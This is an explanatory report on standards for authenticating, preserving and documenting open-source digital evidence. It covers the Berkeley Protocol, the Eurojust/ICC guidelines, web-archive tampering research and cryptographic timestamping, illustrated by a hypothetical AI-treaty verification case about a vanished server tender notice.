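# Standards for authenticating, preserving and documenting digital open-source evidence

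## Open-source evidence and the ways it can be challenged

Open-source information is information that any member of the public can observe, buy or request. It includes web pages, videos, commercial satellite images, company filings and trade records, and has nothing to do with open-source software. War-crimes investigators, journalists and weapons inspectors rely on it because they often cannot reach the place they are investigating or a government will not let them in. Courts and UN bodies have had to work out when it is good enough to act on. Anyone checking from outside whether a country was keeping an agreement on artificial intelligence would face the same problem.

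The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, counts a website as open even if visitors must register, so long as anyone may do so. A paid database also counts, provided the seller does not restrict it to the police or licensed investigators. Information obtained by request counts if the request is made under freedom-of-information law, under which a state agency has to answer everybody in the same way. Information obtained by messaging an engineer is closed-source. OHCHR treats a hacked file as technically open once it is on the web, because anyone can read it, but warns that law or ethics may limit what an investigator can do with it.

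Investigators use this material either as a lead or as evidence. Mehandru and Koenig, in *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights*, describe lead information as pointing investigators towards potential evidence, such as a witness or a document. A wrong lead wastes time, but evidence supports a finding against somebody, who will contest it. Gillett and Fan (2023), in *Expert Evidence and Digital Open Source Information*, say that digital open-source information becomes digital open-source evidence when someone collects it for use as evidence.

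OHCHR accepts a plain screenshot for internal work but wants a more thorough capture of anything that may later help to prove a fact. An investigator seldom knows, on the day an item is captured, which use it will have. The standard of proof, or how sure the decision-maker must be, depends on the forum. International criminal courts convict only beyond reasonable doubt, whereas commissions of inquiry have mostly used "reasonable grounds to believe".

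Online investigators and arms-control negotiators use "verification" to mean different things. Investigators mean content verification, which is checking whether an item is genuine and shows what people say it shows. Negotiators mean treaty verification, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines as "checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules". Successful content verification does not guarantee successful treaty verification. For example, an analyst can establish that a photograph of a data centre is real, recent and correctly located without learning whether the data centre breaks any rule.

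No international body carries out treaty verification for AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed only to a dialogue and a channel for incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). On 24 November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) was still calling for further research and testing of mechanisms that "vary in maturity".

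### A tender notice that disappears

Suppose such a body existed and policed a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP). One of its analysts finds a notice on a provincial procurement portal. A state-owned company is inviting bids for 2,000 servers, each with eight AI chips, for a new building on the edge of a named city. The government has declared no data centre there. The analyst takes a screenshot, and a week later the page returns an error.

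The disappearance proves little by itself, because portals clear out expired notices and an office may withdraw a notice to correct it. But doubters can no longer check the original page, so the evidence now depends on the copy. If the body goes on to accuse the government of hiding a data centre, the government's lawyers can ask five questions: Is the notice genuine? Is the copy unchanged? Who made it? Does it show what the analyst says it shows? Does anything independent support it?

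An item is authentic if it is what it is claimed to be in origin, time and place. For this notice, that means the company published it on this portal, in this particular week, about this site. Mehandru and Koenig name three common ways in which online items mislead, and all three can apply to a tender. The first is misattribution, as when someone recirculates a real notice from three years ago, or for another city, under a new date. The second is technical manipulation, which takes about a minute here because anyone can alter the text of a web page in their own browser and capture the result. The third is staging, which is harder to detect. A company might post a real notice on the real portal for servers it never means to buy, to mislead a rival or impress a ministry.

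A staged notice would be authentic, but its content would still be false. For a video of someone making a statement, OHCHR likewise has the investigator authenticate the recording and then separately check whether the speaker's statement is true.

Integrity is narrower and means only that a file has not changed since capture. The usual way to show this is with a hash value, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file. The widely used algorithm SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but changing the word to "Hello" produces a string that begins 185f8db3 and differs throughout the rest as well. If the analyst computes the screenshot's hash value on the day of capture, and the government's own expert gets the same string two years later, nobody has changed the screenshot in between, for example by editing 200 servers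 to read 2,000.

That assurance starts only when the file is hashed, and a forged screenshot can be hashed like any other file. An analyst who keeps both the file and its hash value could also replace both. This is one reason why courts typically expect a chain of custody (the dated record of everyone who held an item and what they did with it) and why careful investigators have an outsider sign and date the hash value, which is known as a trusted timestamp. OHCHR notes that archivists use "authenticity" to mean only that an item has not changed since collection. The wider legal sense is safer to use, because a forgery can also remain unchanged in an archive for years.

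Provenance covers who made the tender notice and how it reached the analyst. The analyst may never have seen the original page, and may have taken the text from a firm that copies tenders from hundreds of portals and sells the feed, or from a post by an anonymous account. Errors in dates or quantities can enter at any of these steps. OHCHR advises investigators to describe a copy as the first found online, rather than the first online, because someone may have deleted an earlier copy or shared it by email before it reached the web.

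OHCHR regards knowing a document's author as helpful but not generally critical, because there are other ways to authenticate it. For a tender, these might include a reference number that fits the portal's series or a contact address that the company uses elsewhere. The motives of whoever supplied the copy also matter, and a notice that surfaces through a rival government's ministry deserves closer scrutiny. Gillett and Fan point out a further difficulty specific to courtrooms. The people who collect such material remotely usually had no part in creating it, so a court will normally need an expert to explain it.

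Now suppose the government concedes all of that. It can still ask what the notice proves. Probative value is how far an item, if accepted, helps to prove or disprove a fact, and the answer depends heavily on which fact. The tender is good evidence that the company wanted servers. It is weaker evidence that anybody delivered them, weaker again that they are running, and close to no evidence of what they compute. Some arithmetic with invented but plausible figures makes the point. Two thousand servers with eight chips each come to 16,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, then ninety days (about 7.8 million seconds) of uninterrupted training would use

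16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

That would be five times a cap of 10^25 FLOP. But only the number of chips comes from the notice. The analyst may be able to get the speed of each chip from the technical specification, if they saved the attachments. The 40 per cent and the ninety days are assumptions, and the company could instead use the same machines during that time to answer users' questions with a finished model, which adds nothing to training compute. The analyst can therefore defend the claim that the company sought enough capacity to exceed the cap, but not the claim that it exceeded the cap.

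The remaining question is whether the claim is corroborated, meaning supported by a source that does not depend on the first one. Three newspaper stories about the tender count as only one source if all three reporters worked from the analyst's screenshot. Investigators call this fault circular reporting. Suppose the analyst starts with odds of one to four that there is an undeclared data centre at this site, and judges that such a notice is four times as likely to appear if the project is real as if it is not. The notice then brings the odds to even. A satellite image of a large new substation beside the site would bring them to four to one, if it is equally strong evidence and independent of the notice. A newspaper story that repeats the screenshot leaves the odds at even, regardless of how many people read it.

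Mehandru and Koenig call the combination of physical, documentary and testimonial evidence the "gold standard". For the tender, that might be a satellite image of the building, a customs entry for the servers and testimony from an electrician who worked on the site. But each piece has to bear on the point in dispute, and the image corroborates only the building, not the chips inside it.

### What AI development leaves in public view

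Analysts can hope for more corroboration for some kinds of fact than for others. Large-scale AI development needs land, electricity, imported hardware and specialised staff, and each of these tends to leave traces that outsiders can find.

| Trace | Where the public may find it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Satellite images, planning files, construction tenders | Who uses the building and what equipment it holds |
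| Power | Grid-connection applications, new substations, generator permits, visible cooling equipment | How much of the electricity goes to AI chips |
| Chip shipments | Customs records, company accounts, purchase notices | Where the chips end up after resale, and any smuggled ones |
| Papers | Technical reports, descriptions of released models | Failed or secret training runs, and whatever the developer chose to omit |
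| Hiring | Job advertisements, professional profiles, author lists | What the staff are working on now |

Not every country publishes all of these, and a government with something to hide can stop publishing them. Some also bear more directly on a rule than others. *AI needs trust*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Australia has 160 data centres and 90 more in development, but counting the buildings cannot show how many of them train AI models.

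A cluster of chips usually leaves no public trace of what it is computing. A data centre training a prohibited model can look just like one serving a permitted model to customers, whether seen from the road or from orbit. The exceptions are when a developer publishes how many chip-hours a training run took, or an employee leaks the figure. Baker and colleagues therefore look to features built into the chips, devices attached to them and the staff who work with them, and list satellite images and open-source information only as less robust supplements.

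Electricity data may narrow the gap somewhat. The Lowy Institute cites early results suggesting that patterns of power use can help distinguish AI training from other computing, and proposes pilots that would install measuring instruments in working data centres, with the operator's consent. Public grid-connection files typically give the maximum power a site may draw, which helps to estimate how many chips it could run, but they do not record minute-to-minute changes in load.

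## The Berkeley Protocol's rules for collecting and checking online material

The main written standard for this work is the Berkeley Protocol. In 2009, the Human Rights Center at Berkeley began bringing together lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists to discuss how digital material could expose human rights abuses. It later wrote the Protocol with the UN human rights office (OHCHR). According to OHCHR, courts and UN commissions had been using online videos and posts in a largely ad hoc way, with no common standard for saving or checking them. The two institutions held more than 150 consultations, drew on a working group at the International Criminal Court (ICC), and published an advance version in 2020. The final text followed in 2022 and is available in the UN's six official languages.

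The Berkeley Protocol's forerunners were two UN manuals, the Minnesota Protocol (1991) on investigating suspicious deaths and the Istanbul Protocol (1999) on documenting torture. Like them, it is a guide to professional practice and is not legally binding. Investigators may ignore it, and judges may reject material collected exactly as it recommends. But if opposing counsel asks how a file came into the case, an investigator who followed the protocol can describe a process that other professionals will recognise.

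Material also tends to be used more widely than its collectors expect. A UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar used open-source information in its reports, then had to hand its material to a separate UN body preparing criminal cases. The Gambia relied on the same reports when it sued Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice. OHCHR therefore sets its requirements with courts in mind, and accepts that they may be stricter than those of journalism or campaigning. The tender notice for 2,000 servers, cited in an analyst's weekly report, could likewise become an exhibit in a dispute between governments.

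The Protocol divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification (of content) and investigative analysis. The phases form a cycle because findings from the last phase often lead to more searching.

### Searching, and deciding what to take

Online inquiry covers both searching, which starts from a question, and monitoring, which returns to the same sources over time. For a search, OHCHR wants the investigator to log the question, what they already know, what they are assuming and what they don't know. The log should also include the keywords, and the search engines and search terms that led to useful material. For the tender, it might show that the analyst was looking for undeclared data centres, assumed that a state-owned company would buy through a public portal, and searched for "server" and "computing centre" in both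 the local language and English. The analyst doesn't have to save every page of search results, which would take a lot of work and prove very little. They can write the log after the search, preferably as soon as possible.

Investigators need to list the sites they monitor, why they monitor each one, who does the monitoring and how often. If a program does the monitoring, they also record its name, its version and what they typed into it.

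The log matters because a search engine's results depend on the user's location, device and earlier searches, so a second analyst may not see the same results. OHCHR advises running several queries in several engines, keeping more than one hypothesis open, and working out early what would count as incriminating or exonerating. Here the exonerating material might be a later notice cancelling the purchase, or a declaration that lists the same building under another name. An analyst who searches only for the city's name and "AI chips" could easily miss both.

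These rules suit investigators who have found relevant material, but an AI verification body would also have to defend reports that it had found nothing. A report of "no sign of an undeclared data centre" is only as credible as the list of portals, languages and dates that supports it. The Protocol tells investigators to track their searches, but the details it asks for concern the paths that led to relevant material. The body would need a stricter rule that also covers searches that find nothing.

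Before saving an item, the investigator assesses whether it is relevant, looks reliable at first sight, is likely to disappear and is safe to download. The investigator also considers what duties, such as data protection, come with holding it. This preliminary assessment is meant to avoid collecting material unnecessarily. OHCHR generally prefers selecting items by hand to bulk downloading, partly for privacy and partly because a team that has copied everything may no longer know what it holds. But if an item is likely to disappear, such as a tender with a closing date, the investigator should save the best version available at once and continue checking it afterwards.

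### Eight things to capture, and a minimum of three

For collection, OHCHR lists eight things to capture, and treats three of them as the minimum for evidence in court.

| What to capture | What that means for the tender notice | In the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | The exact address of the notice, not of the portal's home page | Yes |
| HTML source code | The code behind the page, which holds more than a visitor sees | Yes |
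| Full-page capture | An image of the whole notice, with the date and time | Yes |
| Embedded media files | Any photograph or site plan on the page, saved as a separate file | No |
| Embedded metadata | The notice's identifier, its upload time and the uploader's account | No |
| Contextual data | Corrections, bidders' questions, details of the buyer | No |
| Collection data | The analyst's name, their computer's network (IP) address, any alias they used, and the time from an accurate clock | No |
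| Hash value | The fingerprint of each saved file | No |

The minimum oddly leaves out the hash value. An analyst who saves only the first three items can show what the page looked like, but has no quick way to prove that nobody has edited the copy since, and may have no record of who made it. OHCHR says elsewhere that potential evidence may need a sounder method of capture, such as hashing, and acknowledges that standards vary between forums. A body that expects governments to contest its evidence would do better to treat all eight items as its minimum.

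The Protocol's model collection form shows how to hash many files together. Suppose the tender page yields forty files. A program computes a hash value for each file, writes the forty values into a list and then hashes the list. Changing any file would change its hash value in the list, and so change the list's hash value too. The analyst therefore has only one hash value to read out to a witness or send to a colleague for the whole package.

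Investigators should also save each file in its original format, or as close to it as possible, and note any conversion. For example, if the portal offers the technical specification as a word-processor file, the file may contain its author's name and creation date. Converting it to PDF removes those details, even though the document looks the same on screen.

All eight items come from the analyst's computer, however, so even a complete set cannot rule out that the analyst altered the page before saving it. Checking for this requires a copy made by someone else, such as one in a public web archive.

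### Keeping the copies usable

The file as first captured becomes the evidentiary copy, which nobody edits. Staff translate, crop and annotate working copies, ideally in a separate storage system, and record every change, including the making of each copy. Simply re-saving a document in a word processor can change its hash value, even if every word stays the same, so working on the evidentiary copy could leave the team having to explain a harmless mismatch.

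OHCHR borrows from archivists a set of six properties that a stored item has to keep:

- authenticity, in the archivists' narrow sense, which allows changes only if someone documents them;
- availability, meaning that the item still exists, that staff can retrieve it and that they have the legal right to use it;
- identity, usually a unique reference number that tells it apart from every other item;
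- persistence, meaning that the underlying bits are intact and a computer can still process them;
- renderability, meaning that people or machines can still open it with suitable hardware and software;
- understandability, meaning that its intended users can make sense of it.

An archive can preserve some of these and lose others. After fifteen years, the tender's specification might be intact but impossible to open with any current program. It might also open but make no sense to a reader who doesn't know the buyer's abbreviations.

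Because disks fail, OHCHR repeats IT specialists' usual advice to keep at least three copies, on at least two types of storage, with at least one copy in a different place. It also recommends recomputing the hash values of random samples at regular intervals. Sampling is better at detecting widespread damage than isolated damage. If 1 per cent of an archive of 10,000 files is corrupted, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad file (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). If only one file is corrupted, the same sample has a 3 per cent chance of including it. Sampling therefore works well as a test of the storage system, but a file on which an accusation rests needs to be checked individually. When a check fails, the team looks for another copy that still matches the original hash value.

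### Source, file and content

Content verification has three parts, which investigators should carry out separately and then compare with one another.

Source analysis starts by tracing the item back to whoever made or uploaded it. The investigator looks at that source's posting history, affiliations and funding, how specific its claims are, and how soon after the event it made them. OHCHR advises writing "first copy found online" rather than "first copy online", because an earlier copy may turn up later. If the government's lawyers produce a post from the day before the portal's notice, an analyst who described the notice as the first copy found is still right, and can explain where they looked.

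In technical analysis, the investigator checks whether anyone has altered the file itself. The investigator reads the metadata and the page's source code and may call in a forensic examiner. Missing metadata is weak evidence of forgery, because social media platforms routinely strip or replace it when they process an upload. When this happens, the investigator has to check the item in other ways.

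In content analysis, investigators assess whether what the item shows is true. They pick out distinctive features, such as buildings or insignia, and compare them with facts established from other sources, such as the weather that day. This work includes geolocation and chronolocation. The length of a shadow, for instance, helps to establish the time of day. Investigators also check whether the item is complete and internally consistent, and whether other evidence supports it.

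An analyst can sometimes spot an internal contradiction just by reading the document. Suppose the tender gives a budget of 40 million dollars for its 2,000 servers. That is 20,000 dollars each, far too little for a machine with eight AI chips. The buyer may want a less powerful machine, the budget may cover only a first instalment, or someone may have added a zero to the quantity.

Source, technical and content analysis can lead to different conclusions. A staged tender could pass the first two. Only content analysis has much chance of exposing it, mainly by checking it against outside evidence, such as satellite images that show no building work months later.

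In the last phase, investigative analysis, investigators interpret the material they have and identify gaps. They may first have to translate it, combine data sets or change formats, working only on copies and recording what they did. Tenders need particular care in translation. If the translator writes "server" where the original has "cabinet", the chip count may be several times too low, because one cabinet can hold many servers. The Protocol then offers a range of analytical techniques, including comparing images, mapping incidents and charting connections between people. The written report should describe the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work, and should include gaps in the data and any evidence against its conclusions.

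### What the Protocol leaves to its users

The Protocol's six phases do not specify how much checking is enough. There is no scoring system and no required number of sources. Two analysts could both follow the Protocol fully when checking the tender notice, and one might accept it because its reference number fits the portal's series, while the other waits for a satellite image. OHCHR says it took a flexible approach because its readers have different mandates, powers and resources. Investigators therefore have to take the threshold for a finding from another source. The United Nations fact-finding mission for Sudan, for example, reported in September 2025 that it makes a finding only when it has reasonable grounds to believe it, and listed the authentication of open-source material as a separate step.

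This restraint has some merit, because a fixed rule such as "two independent sources" would be easy to apply but also easy to game. A company staging a fake project could post a tender on one site and job advertisements on another. But a body that judges several governments could hardly leave the matter to each analyst, because the first government it accused would ask why a similar notice from a rival had led to no accusation.

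The Protocol also leaves the choice of tools open, which has helped it stay current because it does not depend on any product that might since have closed. On hashing, it tells investigators only to follow the currently accepted standard. For software, it suggests asking who owns a tool, whether outsiders have audited it, where it stores data and who can see that data. It warns that a commercial supplier may give in to government pressure for access, and that opposing parties may challenge a free tool in court. An AI verification body would have an extra reason to ask about ownership, because some of the largest cloud companies also develop AI and the body could end up storing evidence about a company on that company's machines.

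The third limit comes from the Protocol's purpose. OHCHR wrote it for atrocity investigations, but says the guidance can apply to other types. The rules on hashing and custody apply unchanged to a tender or a customs record. Other parts fit AI treaty verification less well. The Protocol discusses at length violent footage that platforms take down, the strain of watching it, and people who are missing from the record because they have no phone. AI treaty verification would have to deal with states that decide which records to publish, and with estimates of chips or FLOP that need a stated range of error. The Protocol tells investigators to ask whether government statistics are complete and to report uncertainties, but it gives no method for quantifying incompleteness or uncertainty.

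### The Eurojust and ICC guidelines

Much of the material that reaches prosecutors comes from volunteers and campaign groups. *Documenting International Crimes and Human Rights Violations for Criminal Accountability Purposes* (2022) is a shorter guide for them. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, wrote it with the EU's network of war-crimes prosecutors and the ICC prosecutor's office after civil society groups asked for guidance. It consists of dos and don'ts, and its single page on online investigations refers readers to the 2020 version of the Protocol.

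The minimum for an online item is the same three things, and most of the rest of the Protocol's list appears as additional information. In places the text says "hashtag" where it must mean hash value. Eurojust and the ICC add one new suggestion, that groups consider recording the network traffic during capture. The recording contains the data exchanged between the collector's computer and the website, with the server's address and the time of each exchange. It is much harder to fake convincingly than a screenshot. But most websites encrypt this traffic, so the collector would also have to save the session's keys for anyone to be able to read the page from the recording.

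The guidelines cover custody in more detail than the Protocol does. A group should log who had access to each item, why, and when the access began and ended. It should also record what it knows about the source's motive for sharing the item. A template has columns for who released the item, who received it and why. Groups should keep their analysis separate from the factual record so that a prosecutor can use the files without having to adopt the group's conclusions. Eurojust and the ICC state that the authorities will always carry out their own analysis.

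The two texts differ most in how far the reader should take an investigation. The Protocol guides an investigator through to writing a report or testifying in court. Eurojust and the ICC want civil society groups to share what they have with the authorities as soon as possible, and to leave detailed witness interviews to official investigators wherever they can. An AI verification body could well divide the work the same way, because think tanks and journalists would probably spot many undeclared sites before it did. A one-page guide might persuade them to send a full capture with a hash value instead of a screenshot.

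### Use so far, and a request for feedback

NSI's *The Berkeley Protocol as a New Guide for Strengthening Digital Investigation Methods* (2022) summarises a talk in which two of the Protocol's coordinators, Lindsay Freeman and Alexa Koenig, described its early use in investigations in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine. In Myanmar, investigators used satellite images and street cameras to document the removal of bodies, and posts on Twitter and Facebook to work out the order of events. The coordinators have an interest in the Protocol's success, and their examples do not show whether the investigators would have done worse without it.

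UN teams were doing similar work in 2025, though they may not have been following the Protocol. An official quoted by UNOG Newsroom, a UN news service in Geneva, said that for the human rights office's report on killings in Bangladesh, digital forensics experts analysed images to check what interviewers had heard. The Sudan mission was authenticating its online material with a secretariat at about 40 per cent of capacity, because the United Nations was short of cash. Capturing eight things for every item and keeping three copies of each is a lot of work for a team that size.

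An undated *Call for Feedback* from UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center and InterJust, issued in cooperation with the UN human rights office, asks how the Protocol works in practice, including who applies it, where it falls short and what has changed since 2020. The answers are intended to inform future guidance, but the call announces no new edition. It also asks investigators who use AI where they most need help. The 2020 Protocol offers them little beyond a warning about bias in automated data processing. Its cover shows a fake satellite image made with AI, but its chapter on checking contains no separate procedure for detecting such images.

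## The Wayback Machine and stronger ways to preserve a web page

The Wayback Machine, a free service of the Internet Archive, an American nonprofit library, holds the best-known outside copies of web pages. Its crawlers (programs that visit and save pages) have been copying the web since 1996, and anyone can ask it to save a particular page immediately. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the collection held more than 900 billion pages by January 2025. The address of each capture includes its date and time to the second. If a capture of the tender notice from the day of the analyst's screenshot also shows 2,000 servers, the government will find it hard to argue that the analyst typed the number in.

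Many pages disappear before anyone thinks to save them. The Internet Archive's *Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine*, a help page last updated in June 2026, cites a 2024 Pew Research Center study which found that 38 per cent of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. The archive estimates that it holds copies of about 15 per cent of the vanished pages. TU Braunschweig's *Memories at risk* (2025) reports that thousands of US government pages went offline in February 2025. Human Rights Watch reported in 2020 that 11 per cent of the social media items cited in its reports had gone.

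### How American courts treat a capture

American courts have ruled on Wayback captures since at least 2004. That year a federal court in Illinois let a defendant use printouts of the plaintiff's old website because an affidavit (a sworn written statement) from the Internet Archive supported them, according to the law firm Siskinds. Three years later, in *Novak v. Tucows*, the owner of an online pet supply business sued two domain registrars in New York and vouched for his printouts himself. The court struck them out because he had no personal knowledge that they were what he claimed. Law Journal Newsletters' *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2018) describes the case as one of the earliest to discuss this problem.

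The affidavit is cheap by the standards of litigation. In 2019 the Internet Archive charged $250 per request plus $20 for each page, or $30 for a downloadable file, according to LexisNexis (2019). The Archive would still prefer lawyers to get the other side's agreement, or to ask the judge to accept the capture without formal proof. The State Bar of Michigan suggests asking the opponent to admit that the capture is accurate, or questioning under oath whoever maintains the website. An AI verification body could similarly send the capture to the government and ask whether the government disputes it.

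Two additions to the US *Federal Rules of Evidence* have made authentication simpler since December 2017. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that a record came from an electronic process that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person do the same for data copied from a device or file, after checking the copy by "digital identification", which usually means comparing hash values. The party using the record must notify the other side in advance, but need not call a witness unless there is a real challenge. An archive employee could certify a Wayback capture under 902(13), and the analyst's technician could certify a copied file under 902(14).

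Eltgroth (2009), in *Best Evidence and the Wayback Machine*, separated two questions about authenticity: whether a printout matches the file on the archive's server, and whether that file matches what the site's owner put up. An archive employee can confirm that the printout matches the file. It is harder to confirm that the file matches the original page, because a program saved the page and probably nobody at the archive looked at it.

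### How outsiders can change an archived page

A web page usually consists of many files, including text, images and scripts. The archive saves them separately, sometimes on different dates, and the reader's browser reassembles them when the capture is opened. For this to work, the archive has to rewrite the page's links so that they lead to saved copies. Nelson (2018), a computer scientist who studies web archives, joked that saving the page meant having to "completely change it".

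*Rewriting History* (Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, 2017) showed that outsiders could change what an archived page shows without breaking into the archive's servers. The archive's rewriting of addresses misses those that a script builds by joining pieces of text, so the reader's browser fetches these files from the live web, from whoever owns the domain today. The researchers found a 2011 capture of the Reuters home page that requested a script from a domain nobody owned any more. They bought the domain and replaced a headline and picture for everyone who opened the capture, then switched the attack off.

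Attackers could also exploit missing files. When an archived page needs a file, the archive supplies the copy saved nearest to the page's date, however distant. If the archive had never saved the file, the owner of the file's domain could publish a malicious version today, ask the archive to save it, and so insert it permanently into a page from 2000. Advertisers had a third method, which was to plant code in an advert before the page was captured. On the live web, browsers stop an advert's code from altering the page around it because the two come from different domains. In the archive, both come from the archive's domain, so the advert's code could rewrite the whole page.

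Lerner's dissertation, which includes the study, reports that at least one of these attacks was possible on 73 per cent of 2,692 sites that had ranked among the 500 most popular, and on 80 per cent of 7,000 sites sampled from the top million, though only the owners of particular domains could carry them out. The researchers also checked 840 captures cited in American legal documents. Of these, 57 loaded content from the live web, and in 37 of those an attacker could have rewritten the entire page. The researchers had no reason to think anyone had done so.

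The Wayback Machine responded by instructing browsers not to load files from outside the archive and showing readers the dates of a page's component files. In 2025 Kirchner and colleagues got around that instruction by putting code in a page that, once archived, opened one of the archive's own error pages in a hidden frame. The error page lacked the instruction, so the code could fetch outside files through it. They tested eight archives and could deceive all of them in some way. In seven, they could change captures of their own websites long after the archive had made them. Perma.cc, a service run by Harvard's law library, patched its software within weeks, while the Internet Archive was still considering the findings in May 2025.

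These later attacks matter more for the tender because the attacker is the site's own publisher. A portal operator who planned ahead could make the archived notice show 200 servers. The attack changes what the reader sees but not the stored files, so an investigator should download those files as well as print the page, and look for the quantity in the original HTML. Kirchner and colleagues say that finding the hostile code is difficult even for experts.

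Only archive.today resisted later changes by publishers, because it removes scripts from its captures. But readers also have to trust whoever runs an archive. In February 2026, Wikipedia editors found that archive.today's operator had altered some captures during a feud with a blogger, replacing an alias the operator had used with the blogger's name. English Wikipedia then decided to remove its almost 700,000 links to the site, according to *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026). Anyone who had saved a capture and timestamped its hash value before it was altered could have proved the change.

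### Sites that keep the archive out

A growing number of publishers block the Internet Archive because they fear that AI companies will use its copies as training data. In April, Lozo (2026) reported that 241 sites were refusing the Archive's crawler. By May, the journalism site Nieman Lab had counted more than 340 local news outlets that limited the Archive's access, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). Reddit also blocks the crawler, while the Guardian allows it but keeps its articles out of the Archive's public interface, according to a summary of WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). None of the publishers Nieman Lab interviewed could name an AI company that had taken their articles through the Archive.

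These gaps affect sources that an AI verification body would want to use, since local papers cover planning disputes over data centres and engineers discuss hardware on Reddit. A site's owner can also ask the archive to exclude the site, so a capture that is public today may be unavailable next year. The body should request a Wayback capture where it can, but it also needs to make its own captures.

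### Building a stronger capture

The analyst starts by recording what the site sends. A WARC file, the standard format for web archives, stores each request the browser made and each response it received, with their technical headers. A WACZ file combines WARC files in a single zip file with an index, a list of pages and a hash value for each component. A reader can replay the tender page in an ordinary browser after the portal has gone. It is safer to do this on a computer with no internet connection, so that the browser can't load live files into the replay. Tools that make these files usually record the page after decryption, so the analyst doesn't have to save the session's keys. But anyone who knows the format can write a false WARC file from scratch.

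Next the analyst computes a SHA-256 hash value. The choice of algorithm matters because the people under investigation may have written the file. Some archives still use MD5 and SHA-1, older algorithms for which researchers have made pairs of different files with the same hash value. A company could prepare two versions of the tender's specification with the same MD5 value, one for 2,000 servers and one for 200. It could post the first, wait to be accused and then produce the second, and the analyst's recorded value would match both. Nobody has published a practical way to do this with SHA-256, and finding such a pair by random trial would take about 2^128 attempts. Because SHA-256 may be broken while the evidence is still needed, it makes sense to record a second value from a different family of algorithms, such as SHA3-512.

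The analyst then sends the hash value to a timestamp authority, a company or public body that follows the RFC 3161 standard. The authority never sees the file. It adds the time to the hash, signs both and returns a token that anyone can check against the authority's public certificate. The token proves that the file existed by that time, though the file may be older. If the token is five weeks older than the government's denial, the analyst cannot have forged the capture in response.

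A timestamping authority may lose control of its signing key, so a body that expects hostile questions might use two authorities in different countries. It could also anchor the hash value in a blockchain. OpenTimestamps, a free service, combines many users' hash values into one and puts that in a Bitcoin transaction, which thousands of computers store. Changing the record later would mean redoing an enormous amount of computation. Bitcoin's timestamps can be off by an hour or two, which is accurate enough for a tender notice but not for deciding which of two posts made ten minutes apart came first.

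A digital signature adds the analyst's identity to the record, provided the analyst signs the hash value with a private key that nobody else holds. It is best to sign before requesting the timestamp, so that the token covers the signature too. Otherwise someone who later stole the key could produce new signatures and claim they were old. Finally, the body sends copies of the file, signature and token to separate custodians, such as its own archive and a university library, so that no one person can replace them all.

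### One timestamp for 1,024 captures

A team that saves hundreds of pages a week can timestamp them together by combining their hashes in a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s. Suppose the team has 1,024 captures. It hashes each file, joins the hash values in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 values. The next round leaves 256. After ten rounds (1,024 = 2^10), one value remains, called the root. The team timestamps and publishes only the root.

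Say the tender notice is capture 613. To prove it was in the set, the team hands over the file and ten sibling hashes, one for each round.

| Round | Captures covered by the sibling hash | Captures covered after joining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 614 | 613–614 |
| 2 | 615–616 | 613–616 |
| 3 | 609–612 | 609–616 |
| 4 | 617–624 | 609–624 |
| 5 | 625–640 | 609–640 |
| 6 | 577–608 | 577–640 |
| 7 | 513–576 | 513–640 |
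| 8 | 641–768 | 513–768 |
| 9 | 769–1,024 | 513–1,024 |
| 10 | 1–512 | 1–1,024 |

The government's expert hashes the file, joins the result to the first sibling in the right order, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining sibling in the table. The final hash must equal the published root, and it won't if anyone has changed a single character of the notice. The ten siblings take up 320 bytes, compared with 32,768 for a full list of hash values, and a set of about a million captures would need only twenty siblings. The expert sees none of the other 1,023 files, which may concern other countries.

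That secrecy also makes cheating possible. A dishonest team could put two versions of the notice into the tree, one with 200 servers and one with 2,000, and later reveal whichever suited it. The government could not detect this from a single proof, but a neutral auditor with access to the whole set could.

### What a timestamped capture leaves unproved

None of these steps shows that the portal sent the page. Most websites encrypt their connections with TLS. The server proves its identity with a certificate at the start of a visit, then agrees with the browser on secret keys that both use to authenticate the rest of the exchange. Because the analyst's browser holds those keys, the analyst could use them to fabricate a reply that passes the same checks. Ordinary TLS can therefore assure the analyst that the page came from the portal, but it gives the analyst no proof to show anyone else. Eurojust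 and the ICC suggest recording network traffic, but those recordings have the same weakness.

The portal may also send different pages to different visitors. Kirchner and colleagues asked each of the eight archives to save at least 195 test pages and logged the crawlers that arrived. The Wayback Machine's crawlers came from 19 IP addresses, all on the archive's own network, so a server could easily recognise them and send a harmless page instead. The saved page would not show that this had happened. Archive.today was the hardest to identify, with 47 addresses on 27 networks. A portal could single out an investigator's office in the same way.

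The simplest remedy is to capture the page from several places, for example an office, a home connection in another country and a mobile phone. If all three captures show 2,000 servers, it is unlikely that the page was tailored to one visitor. The team has to find people or rent connections abroad, and each visit gives the portal's operator another chance to notice the team's interest. One analyst with control of all three devices could still forge all three captures, so it is better if some come from independent archivists, such as a national library.

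Asking a public archive to save a page can expose the team's investigation. Perma.cc publishes a list of newly saved pages, and within a week the researchers' test pages there had received 2,759 requests from unrelated visitors, mostly automated crawlers. A team that wants to avoid alerting the company should make its private captures first, though the page may change before the team requests a public copy.

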